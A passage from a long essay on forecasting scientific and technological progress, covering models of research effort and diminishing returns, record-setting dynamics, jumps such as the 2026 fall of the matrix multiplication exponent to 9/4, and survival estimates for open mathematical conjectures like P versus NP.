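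The most serious objection is that these methods ignore partial results. Cotton-Barratt replies that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of the difficulty, so solving the other parts may bring a solution hardly any closer. For the Riemann hypothesis, the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line was uninformative in this way. In computer chess, though, ignoring the ratings would have discarded the best evidence available. AI falls somewhere between these cases. If AGI by Davidson's definition has not been developed by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version counts the six years since 2020 as six more failures and lowers the chance of AGI in the following year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Over those six years, AI progressed from GPT-3 to systems that helped Levent Alpöge produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A prior that counts such years only as failures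 can be a reasonable starting point, but it is a poor final forecast because it ignores this progress.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

Total effort also leaves out how researchers divided their work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches and must divide a fixed amount of effort among the existing ones. Each approach is either flawed, in which case it never works, or valid, in which case it succeeds at a random time that is sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver can't observe which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is.

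If the difficulty is known, the solver should work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it and never return. Failure with a second approach then gives no information about the first. When the difficulty is unknown, failure with the second approach suggests that the problem is hard, so the first approach may have needed more time.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If time is in years, a valid approach takes half a year on average for an easy problem and a year for a hard one. The best plan is to spend 1.06 years on the first approach, the same on a second, then about seven weeks on both together before trying a third. Bayes' rule gives the solver's beliefs along the way:

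| | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 75% |
| After 1.06 years on the first approach | 60% | 41% |
| After 1.06 more years on the second | 69% | 43% |

The first approach now looks slightly more likely to be valid, but it would probably take longer to work. These effects almost cancel out, so returning to it is about as promising as before. A new approach is now less promising, because even a valid one would probably be slow, and thinking of one still takes effort. The solver therefore returns to the old approaches for a while before trying to think of another.

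The same amount of failed effort is therefore stronger evidence that a problem is hard when it is spread over several approaches than when it is all spent on one. If the solver in the example had spent all 2.12 years on the first approach, the chance that the problem is hard would be 57% instead of 69%, because a flaw in that approach could explain the whole failure.

Wu's model describes the best strategy rather than what researchers do. It also assumes that all approaches look equally promising at first, which is more realistic for screening thousands of chemical compounds than for choosing a proof strategy. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from old ideas is at least a reminder that abandoned methods can still be useful.

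Surprisingly, the model also implies that as long as even a hard problem can be solved, the solver should never stop trying new approaches, even when a solver who knew the problem was hard would not have started. After enough failure, the solver concludes that all the existing approaches are flawed. Flawed approaches fail whether the problem is easy or hard, so the solver's estimate of difficulty drifts back towards where it began, and a new approach becomes worth trying again. If "hard" means impossible, the solver tries only a limited number of approaches.

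## The view that results get harder while effort grows

Progress can also follow a straight line when each step is harder than the last, as long as effort grows fast enough to make up for it. Suppose that progress P follows the logarithm of cumulative effort E, as in Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns, and that effort grows exponentially at a rate g:

P = a ln E, where E = E₀e^(gt)

P = a ln E₀ + agt

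This is a straight line in time with slope ag. The forecasts differ from those of the averaging view only when the growth of effort changes.

The table shows progress, measured in years at the old pace, in three possible futures for a field whose effort has long grown by 5% a year. A forecaster who extended the old trend would expect the figures in the second column in all three cases.

| Years from now | Effort keeps growing | Yearly effort stays level | Yearly effort doubles at once, then keeps growing |
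|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 22 | 52 |
| 80 | 80 | 32 | 94 |

When effort levels off, progress slows gradually. After ten years the shortfall is about a fifth, which is also the typical random error for a field that makes 50 advances in that time, so a forecaster could easily miss it. But a target that was 40 years away at the old pace is now 128 years away. When effort doubles, the pace of progress doubles too, but it gradually returns to the old pace as the work gets harder. The field ends up about 14 years ahead of where it would have been. Progress stays faster permanently only if effort grows at a faster rate.

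### Why each record is harder to beat

Research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. To explain this, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as a random search. Researchers draw possible production techniques from a probability distribution, and a draw leads to a patent only if it beats the best technique so far.

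The simplest version has one product and a distribution that never changes. After n draws, the next draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all n + 1, so its chance of setting a record is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. The first 100 draws contain 5.2 records on average, the first 1,000 contain 7.5 and the first 10,000 contain 9.8, so the average number of records grows with the logarithm of effort.

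A sixfold rise in the number of researchers over forty years is growth of about 4.5% a year. If the total number of draws for each product has long grown at that rate, each product has roughly a 4.5% chance of a new record every year. An economy with 1,000 products then gets about 45 patents a year, both at the start of the forty years and at the end, when it has six times as many researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the number of patents per year would halve in 22 years.

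How much each record improves on the last depends on how the quality of techniques is distributed. Under a Pareto distribution, the average percentage gain stays the same, so a steady flow of records produces exponential growth. With a bell curve, the percentage gains shrink over time. Kortum found that exponential growth requires a Pareto distribution, at least for the best techniques. With a Pareto exponent of 2, finding a technique ten times as good takes about a hundred times as many draws.

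Kortum's earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, suggests that firms are willing to spend more on research for each patent because a growing economy makes each patent more valuable. On this account, the straight line depends on growing markets as well as on the supply of ideas.

### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for the same pattern in separate industries, products and firms. For each, they divided the yearly growth rate of a progress measure by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by researchers' wages. They called the result research productivity. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth.

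The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Research on crops rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing by about 1% a year.

In medicine, research on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of drugs approved per researcher fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Their measure of productivity had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so research in a field can become easier for a time before it becomes harder.

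Across the American economy, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since 1930, while economic growth has been constant at best. Bloom and colleagues concluded that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity by comparing a percentage growth rate with an absolute number of researchers. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, the chip industry has become far more productive. Michael Webb, a co-author, defended the paper's definition by arguing that a discovery typically brings a percentage gain. A material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets engineers fit about 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This argument is reasonable for chips but less obviously right in other fields, and a commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*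 asked why this should be the benchmark for "harder". The forecast is the same under either definition, because chip density grew at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew 18-fold.

### An equation for the growth of knowledge

Economists often describe such data with an equation for the level of technology, A:

(dA/dt) / A = cR^λ / A^β

The left side is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort per year and c is a constant. The parameter β measures diminishing returns as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. The parameter λ (unrelated to the arrival rate λ in the averaging view) measures how well research can be divided among more people. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers achieve only twice the growth in a given year, because some duplicate one another's work.

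In 1990 the economist Paul Romer assumed that β was 0 and λ was 1, which makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. Chad Jones, later a co-author of the Bloom study, pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but economic growth had not risen fivefold. Jones added the term for diminishing returns.

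Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the solution of the equation. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time gives

A^β − A₀^β = βc × (the sum of R^λ over time)

Once A^β is far above its starting value, the logarithm of technology is roughly 1/β times the logarithm of cumulative duplication-adjusted effort, plus a constant. This is the law of logarithmic returns again. If effort grows at rate g, technology eventually grows at rate (λ/β)g.

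Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of λ/β. For chips, the ratio is 35/7, or about 5. For the American economy, it is about ⅓, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures. A 1% increase in effort has accompanied an increase of about 5% in chip density but only about 0.3% in economic productivity.

The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth, but their separate values can't, and those values matter when effort jumps. Suppose effort and technology have both long grown by 5% a year, so the ratio is 1. Yearly effort then rises tenfold overnight and continues to grow by 5% a year. If λ and β are both 1, the next ten years bring as much progress as 40 years at the old pace. If both are 0.2, they bring only about 15 years' worth. In both cases the field should end up 46 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but in the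 second case it takes more than a century to get most of the way there. Two forecasters who agree about past growth could therefore easily disagree this much about the effects of a new funding programme.

Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews, by Neves and Sequeira, of published estimates. The reviews found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, so λ is probably well below 1. They also found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows.

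### What is getting harder

In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander treats steady progress from exponentially growing effort as the null hypothesis. He argues that progress in proportion to the number of researchers would be implausibly fast. If economic growth had risen in proportion to their number since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. Similarly, if ten founders of psychology made ten great discoveries in a generation, today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists should be making a hundred thousand.

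Alexander thinks this happens because researchers make the easy discoveries first. One man discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by examining his own urine, while discovering element 117 required an international collaboration, rare isotopes and a particle accelerator. Other participants at a conference on the Bloom study suggested that only the best few researchers matter and they would be in the field anyway, or that universities now waste researchers' time. Alexander doubts that either explanation is enough, because he sees the same pattern in comparisons with ancient Greece and in marathon records.

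Alexander's examples are good evidence that progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort. They don't establish a logarithmic law, since many other curves also flatten, and he admits that calling something the null hypothesis doesn't explain it. Someone at the conference objected that the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. Alexander replied that trends such as Moore's law had outlasted similar objections, and that AI might one day supply the researchers. But some trends do stop. One of his readers recalled a 1961 magazine article that extrapolated from the trend in travel speed that people would be travelling faster than light by about the 1990s.

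The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the figures of Bloom and colleagues but disputes their explanation. Bloom and colleagues assumed constant returns to adding researchers and to putting ideas to use, so they attributed the whole decline to β. Duplicated research or rules that block new technology could produce the same data.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, suspects that changes in institutions helped cause the slowdown in growth over the past fifty years. In the essay *Draft for comment*, he argues that ideas have presumably always been getting harder to find, yet growth sped up for thousands of years because more researchers and better tools more than made up for this. He accepts that harder ideas explain part of the recent slowdown, but argues that there must also be a cause that changed in the middle of the twentieth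 century, as scientific, corporate, legal and cultural institutions all did. The timing makes institutions a plausible cause, but much else changed in the same decades, and Crawford doesn't measure their effect.

Two recent studies of American firms also suggest that the problem may lie outside the search for ideas. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that an extra dollar of research raised output by much more at the end of the period than at the beginning. To reconcile this with stagnant productivity growth, they argue that research loses its value faster than it used to because rivals overtake it.

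Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and firms that increased their patenting still tended to raise their productivity by about as much as before. But the part of firms' growth not explained by patents declined.

These results weaken the case that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but patents are a doubtful measure of ideas because changes in the law or in business strategy can produce more patents without more invention. Neither study contradicts the figures for chips or crops, which measure progress by a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what rivals do. Those figures are more relevant to forecasting progress on a research problem.

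### Problems of measurement

According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), there are at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and they don't rise and fall together. Effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't work out how to count all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs, so they left it out, along with other cases that had the same problem. Their sample therefore favours technologies whose research is easy to identify.

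Even then, someone has to decide how broadly to count effort. For a chess program, effort could mean the handful of people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose the narrow group grows 100-fold while the broad one doubles, and the program becomes ten times as efficient. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives a λ/β of 0.5 by the narrow count and 3.3 by the broad one. If both groups then double, the first estimate implies an eventual 1.4-fold improvement and the second a tenfold one. In young fields, narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from so few people.

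Spending is also a flawed measure of research effort, because a sudden increase in funding can raise the price of research as well as the amount. Measures of output may be just as uncertain. Economists infer an economy's productivity from other figures, and one estimate of China's annual productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 is 3.6%, while another is roughly zero.

Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test of whether a measure of effort explains progress better than leaving effort out (setting λ to 0). They report that often no available measure passes. The data can't separate smoothly growing effort from the passing of time, so these failures don't mean that effort is irrelevant.

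### Projecting effort before progress

If this view is right, a forecaster should first project effort and then work out how much progress it will produce. For chips, a ratio of 5 and effort growth of 7% a year give the familiar 35% annual growth in density. Suppose effort growth drops to 1% a year, perhaps because the industry can no longer increase its share of the world's engineers. With λ at 1, density growth would fall to about 17% a year after two decades and eventually to 5%. The doubling time would lengthen from two years to four and finally to fourteen, a slowdown that extrapolating the past trend would miss.

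Forecasts of effort can use budgets, student numbers and population. A field can grow faster than the population for a long time by employing a larger share of it, but that share can't exceed 100%. In Chad Jones's model, the economy's long-run growth rate is therefore proportional to population growth, as long as only people do research.

This extra step makes little difference while effort keeps growing at its old rate. That may be why forecasts based on cumulative production did about as well as forecasts based on the calendar in the technology records. The step matters most in young fields. A field that starts with 100 researchers and grows by 30% a year has 10,000 after 18 years and would need a million after 35. Its progress may have followed a straight line from the beginning, but the growth in effort that produced this progress can't last much longer.

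## Does measured progress move smoothly or in jumps?

Extrapolating a trend over time or effort works only if progress is fairly smooth. Researchers have tested whether it is smooth by counting how often someone beats the best result so far and by measuring how far single advances depart from the earlier pace.

### Bursts and plateaus in nine fields

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. They looked for records, meaning attempts that beat every earlier attempt at the same task. Of their nine datasets, the largest supplies 85% of the attempts and covers 2,067 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. Another contains 143,343 protein structures, scored by how well each fits the experimental data. The rest cover superconductors, AI benchmarks, biomedical prediction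 contests, two kinds of programming contest, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which chains of volunteers tried to improve a wheel.

In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long plateaus. The waits between records were heavy-tailed, and most attempts fell within a few long plateaus.

The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records. If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in Kortum's simplest model, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would multiply the total number of records by only 1.3.

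Waits were also correlated. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next record tended to take, so some tasks ended up with far more records than others in the same field. If records arrived independently, the variance in their number would be no larger than the mean, but in the data it grew roughly with the square of the mean. This is a serious problem for the averaging view, because the relative error hardly shrinks as records accumulate.

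Part of the correlation may come from differences between tasks. If some tasks are easy and others hard, most of those with a long recent wait will be hard, as in the earlier example of conjectures with two hazard rates. But a forecaster who can't tell which tasks are hard faces much the same uncertainty whatever causes the correlation.

### How long a plateau lasts

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components and its score is a weighted sum of the components' scores. Each attempt is either radical, replacing every component with a random new version, or incremental, replacing only one component of the best solution so far. Innovators keep trying new versions of that component until they find a better one, then move on to the next component. The model's only adjustable parameter is the share of attempts that are radical.

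Records cluster because each success moves the search to a different component, which may be easy to improve. A component that is already very good can delay incremental progress for a long time.

Suppose that innovators have made n attempts at a task, the last Q of them since the latest record. The chance that the plateau continues for at least w more attempts is roughly

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

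The first factor is the chance that no radical attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that no incremental one does. Each has the same form as Gott's rule, applied first to the whole history of the task and then to the current plateau. For a task with 10,000 attempts so far, the formula gives:

| Attempts since the last record | Chance that the next attempt sets a record | Median further wait | Wait exceeded one time in ten |
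|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 98 | 820 |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 840 | 5,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.03% | 2,800 | 15,000 |

These waits are counted in attempts rather than years. At 1,000 attempts a year, a wait of 2,800 attempts lasts almost three years, but at 10,000 a year it lasts about three months.

The share of radical attempts cancels out of the formula, so there are few ways to adjust the model to fit the data. For the same reason, we can learn little from past waits about how often people try something radical.

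In the model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, so going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the number of records by about 7.5. The relative error shrinks only as 1/√(ln n), so going from 1,000 attempts to a million lowers it by about 30%. If the records were independent, it would fall to less than a twentieth of its initial value.

Yin and Wang also tested the prediction that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution, because more people can make incremental improvements to it. One series of programming contests was fully open at first, but later contests hid the entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. Records also sped up within single contests once the solutions became visible. In closed contests, current record holders kept setting records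 at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

However, the study counts records without measuring their size. A Kaggle entry that improves the best score in the sixth decimal place counts as much as one that halves the error. A chart of the best score could therefore look smooth even though records arrive in bursts.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

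AI Impacts measured the size of jumps in its study of historical technologies. For each advance, its researchers calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure was rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

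The researchers called a jump "substantial" if it was worth at least ten years of expected progress and "large" if it was worth at least a hundred. They did not count catching up, so if a measure stays flat for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero. They also judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend, because a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may only mean that nobody knew the trend.

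The project's 2020 summary listed ten events that each caused a large, clear jump in at least one measure. They included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s.

The count of ten doesn't show how common such jumps are, because the researchers were looking for them. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, and didn't finish investigating about fifty of them. They also favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they tend to occur. Farmer and Lafond's sample of technology costs has nearly the opposite bias, since it includes only products that already worked and were clearly getting cheaper.

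The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose a measure rises from 100 to 200 over ten years and reaches 400 a year later. If the trend is linear, the last year contains 20 years of progress, which is a jump of 19 years. If the trend is exponential, the last year contains one doubling, or ten years of progress, so the jump is nine years and falls below the threshold. Jumps also look larger when the trend is slow, because the same advance equals more years of progress.

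### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The record for matrix multiplication shows how much this matters. The schoolbook method needs about n³ operations for two n × n tables, and since 1969 researchers have lowered the best proved upper bound on the exponent, ω, many times. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main improvements up to early October 2026. The table shows some of them, followed by OpenAI's result from that month:

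| Year | Upper bound on ω | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.0275 |
| 1981 | 2.5220 | 0.2579 |
| 1986 | 2.4790 | 0.0430 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.1035 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | 2.3713 | 0.0024 |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 0.0002 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.1212 |

The falls in 1981, 1990 and October 2026 make up 87% of the total fall since 1969. The average pace of 0.02 a year before 1990 came mostly from the first two of these falls.

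Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster had asked when the bound would reach 2.25. The answer would have depended on how much of the record the forecaster used:

| Period used for the trend | Average fall per year | Forecast wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–2026 | 0.0077 | 16 years |
| 1990–2026 | 0.00012 | 1,010 years |
| 2010–2026 | 0.00016 | 770 years |
| 2021–2026 | 0.00034 | 360 years |

The actual wait was about two months. By AI Impacts' method, the fall to 2.25 was a large jump if the trend starts in 1990 or later, but only a substantial one if it starts in 1969. The longest period gave the best forecast because it was the only one that included earlier jumps. The recent data, which forecasters often prefer because conditions change, covered only the late stages of one method.

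That method was the laser method, which Volker Strassen introduced in 1986 (Quanta Magazine, 2024). All the improvements of the past 40 years relied on it, as Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues point out in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). In the latest version of the method, researchers get a better bound by solving a large optimisation problem. Dupont and colleagues lowered the bound by 0.00016 by increasing the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million and refining their search with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves algorithms. Zadeh lowered it by another 0.00002 in a paper dated 6 October, the day OpenAI released its proof that ω is at most 9/4.

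OpenAI's proof started from the multiplication of polynomials instead. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the idea into an explicit algorithm. The basic step uses c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials to obtain c + 2 results. It overlaps the polynomials so that most of the terms cancel when the products are added up, which leaves a gap where one more result fits. Repeating this step in many variables and combining the results gives a way to multiply matrices, with an exponent as close as desired to

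(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

When c is 10, the bound is 2.367, lower than any the laser method had produced in 40 years. It falls to 2.261 when c is 100 and approaches 9/4 as c grows. If people had started with small values of c and gradually increased them, the record might have fallen quickly but fairly smoothly. OpenAI's model went almost straight to the limit, finding a bound of 2.258 shortly before 9/4.

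In Yin and Wang's terms, this looks like a radical attempt that succeeded after decades of incremental ones. The long plateau provided good evidence that the laser method was nearly exhausted, but very little evidence about whether another method existed.

### A target that did not exist

Most forecasters would have chosen 2 as the target for the exponent. Chris Umans, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted it to be two "because it's beautiful". In a blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that many colleagues told him over the decades that they were extremely confident it was 2, though he had seen no strong argument either way.

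On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better than 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. At the pace of 2010 to 2026, the upper bound would have reached 2 in about 2,360 years, but the correct forecast was that it never would. By August, researchers had covered 84% of the distance from the schoolbook exponent of 3 to the true value, rather than the 63% they would have covered if ω were 2.

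The result is formalized in Lean. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the formal theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. It therefore covers October's upper bound as well as the new lower bound. An independent group rebuilt the formal proof in December, and two separate checking programs accepted it, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The formal version omits the paper's more detailed bound for matrices of a given size. It also omits division as an operation, though Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

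Aaronson describes a similar jump for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the best known method for N data points had needed about N log N operations. In October OpenAI improved this very slightly. In November it proved that the minimum number of linear operations needed is close to N√(log N). A forecaster who had extrapolated from the October improvement would have expected further tiny gains.

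### Many small gains in training speed

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell in 19 steps from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under 3 minutes in January 2025, according to the public list kept by the organiser, Keller Jordan.

No single step reduced the time by more than about a third. On a logarithmic scale, the largest step accounts for 14% of the total improvement and the three largest for about 40%. For matrix multiplication, the largest step accounts for 46% of the fall in ω since 1969. These percentages are comparable because ω is an exponent, so it is already a logarithmic measure of the number of operations.

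The gains came from changes to many parts of the training process, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters), the network design and the arithmetic precision. Most of these changes could be combined, and each entrant could start from the previous record's code.

Even in this case, progress was uneven over time. After almost four months without an improvement, ten records followed in less than seven weeks, and the last nine of them cut the time from 24.9 minutes to 5. Had that pace continued, training would have taken about 40 seconds by mid-January, but it still took 3 minutes. The steps were small but came in a burst, much as Yin and Wang's model would predict.

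### Forecasting the next record

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla published a model for forecasting records. They developed it on video-game speedruns, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible, and then applied it to machine-learning benchmarks. Successive improvements tend to shrink according to a power law, and the model estimates how quickly they shrink for each game or benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla assume that these rates are similar, so when a benchmark has only a few records, the model also uses data from the others to estimate its rate.

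The forecasts were clearly better than predicting no improvement for speedruns, and they were also better for machine-learning benchmarks. This is a modest standard, though it is often hard to beat over short periods, when most tasks are on a plateau. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning were unlikely, but they could not rule them out.

A model of this kind learns from the sizes of past improvements. Applied to matrix multiplication after 1990, it would have correctly predicted further tiny gains for the next 36 years. It is therefore more useful for forecasting next year's benchmark score than for forecasting when someone will find a new method.

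### Which problems progress smoothly

Progress is more likely to be smooth when parts of a problem can be improved separately. A faster optimiser still helps after someone changes the network's design, so the gains in the nanoGPT contest accumulated. In matrix multiplication, the new method replaced the laser method, and four decades of refinements to the laser method contributed little to the final answer.

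Having many contributors makes the record smoother for a similar reason, especially if they can build on one another's work. The programming contests are the best evidence for this, because their rules changed while the type of task stayed the same. But openness smooths the record by adding incremental improvements, so it helps only while such improvements are still available. The laser method was public too, and by 2026 each new paper lowered the exponent by a few ten-thousandths or less.

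A fine-grained measure makes small gains visible. Without one, steady work looks like a single jump, as with a conjecture that is either proved or not. But progress can jump even when the measure is fine-grained. By 2026 researchers were giving the bound on ω to eight or nine decimal places, and it still fell by 0.12 within about two months.

If a single advance accounts for a large share of past progress, as the one in 1981 did for matrix multiplication, another large one is plausible even after decades of tiny gains. A record of many similar steps, like Stockfish's, supports a narrower forecast, at least while the same kinds of improvement keep working.

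## Do past solution times predict future ones? The record in mathematics

Most conjectures have no measure of progress worth extrapolating, so forecasters look at how long earlier conjectures stayed open. The best-documented attempt concerns P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates the question with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking at its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every group of 300.

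In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based this on how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 other problems. A reader objected that such a list leaves out every problem that is still open. This omission can make solution times look much shorter than they are. Suppose mathematicians posed 100 conjectures fifty years ago, and each has had a 1% chance of being solved every year. By now they will have solved about 39, after 23 years on average, but the expected average for all 100 is 100 years.

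Hisano and Sornette therefore included open problems in their 2012 study. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found the dates they needed for 144. Mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of these, and the other 84 were open. Hisano and Sornette chose a hazard rate of 1% a year and calculated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

### Why 41% should have been 11%

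Stephen Cook first presented P versus NP in public at a conference in 1971, as Aaronson mentions in *My Y Combinator podcast*. That is 53 years before 2024, and at 1% a year the chance of a solution within 53 years is

1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%

This would have been the right forecast in 1971. By 2012, however, 41 of the 53 years had passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard rate, only the remaining 12 years matter:

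1 − e^(−0.12) = 11%

Hisano and Sornette write that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone gives their figure. If the hazard rate had been 1% in 1971 and grown by 2% a year, the chance of a solution from 1971 on would have been 61%. If it had been 1% in 2012 and grown at the same pace from then on, the chance over the last 12 years would have been 13%.

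The same correction lowers the other estimates. The table uses an exponential survival curve in each case. Bergal's half-life of 117 years, for a similar list of conjectures, corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year.

| Source of the rate | Chance by 2024, counted from 1971 | Chance by 2024 if still open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 50% | 15% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 41% | 11% |
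| Bergal | 27% | 7% |

P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024, which is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A forecaster who gave a solution by then an 11% chance gave the problem an 89% chance of staying open, compared with 59% for a forecaster who gave a solution a 41% chance. The evidence therefore favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.5.

### Conjectures missing from the lists

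Hisano and Sornette chose their rate by simulating lists of conjectures, but a short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The number of new conjectures in their data grew by about 2% a year. If mathematicians solve a constant share h of the open ones each year, the totals of solved and open conjectures eventually also grow by 2% a year, and the ratio of solved to open settles at h/0.02. Hisano and Sornette dropped all waits shorter than 20 years because they suspected many such conjectures were missing from their data. That left 42 solved and 80 open, so h is 0.02 × 42/80, or 1.05% a year. Including all 144 conjectures would raise h to 1.4% and cut the average wait from 95 years to 70.

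They had good reason to suspect that the list had gaps. At these rates, about 45% of the open conjectures should have been less than 20 years old, but only 4 of the 84 were. A conjecture usually has to go unproved for a while before it is famous enough to be listed, and one proved within a few years may never be listed. Lists of famous conjectures therefore make conjectures in general look harder than they are.

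This matters less for a forecast about a problem that is already famous, but the forecaster still has to count from the right date. If a conjecture became famous only after 50 years, a solution during those years would have kept it off the list of famous problems. Counting those years as failures makes their hazard rate look too low.

Bergal accounted for the open problems with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each problem for as long as it was observed. Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 30, and the other three are still open after 20, 40 and 50 years. At 10 years, one of the five is solved, which leaves 80% open. At 30 years, one of the three conjectures observed for that long is solved, so the estimated share still open drops to two thirds of 80%, or 53%. Looking only at the two solved conjectures would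 suggest that all conjectures are solved within 30 years.

The method can't correct for conjectures that never made it onto the list. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make waits look too short. Hard conjectures may also be more notable, which would make waits look too long. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear whether 117 years is too high or too low.

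Hisano and Sornette also tried four kinds of distribution for the survival curve and could not tell which fitted best. The choice hardly matters for short forecasts. Their log-normal fit gives P versus NP a 12% chance of being solved between 2012 and 2024, compared with 11% for the exponential. The choice matters more for old problems, because the hazard rate eventually falls under the log-normal. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years has a median further wait of 69 years under the exponential fit and about 130 under the log-normal.

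### More mathematicians, but also more conjectures

D. Bolton made a more basic criticism in *New Scientist* in 2011. Past waiting times predict future ones only if the process behind them is stationary, but the number of mathematicians had grown and their methods had improved.

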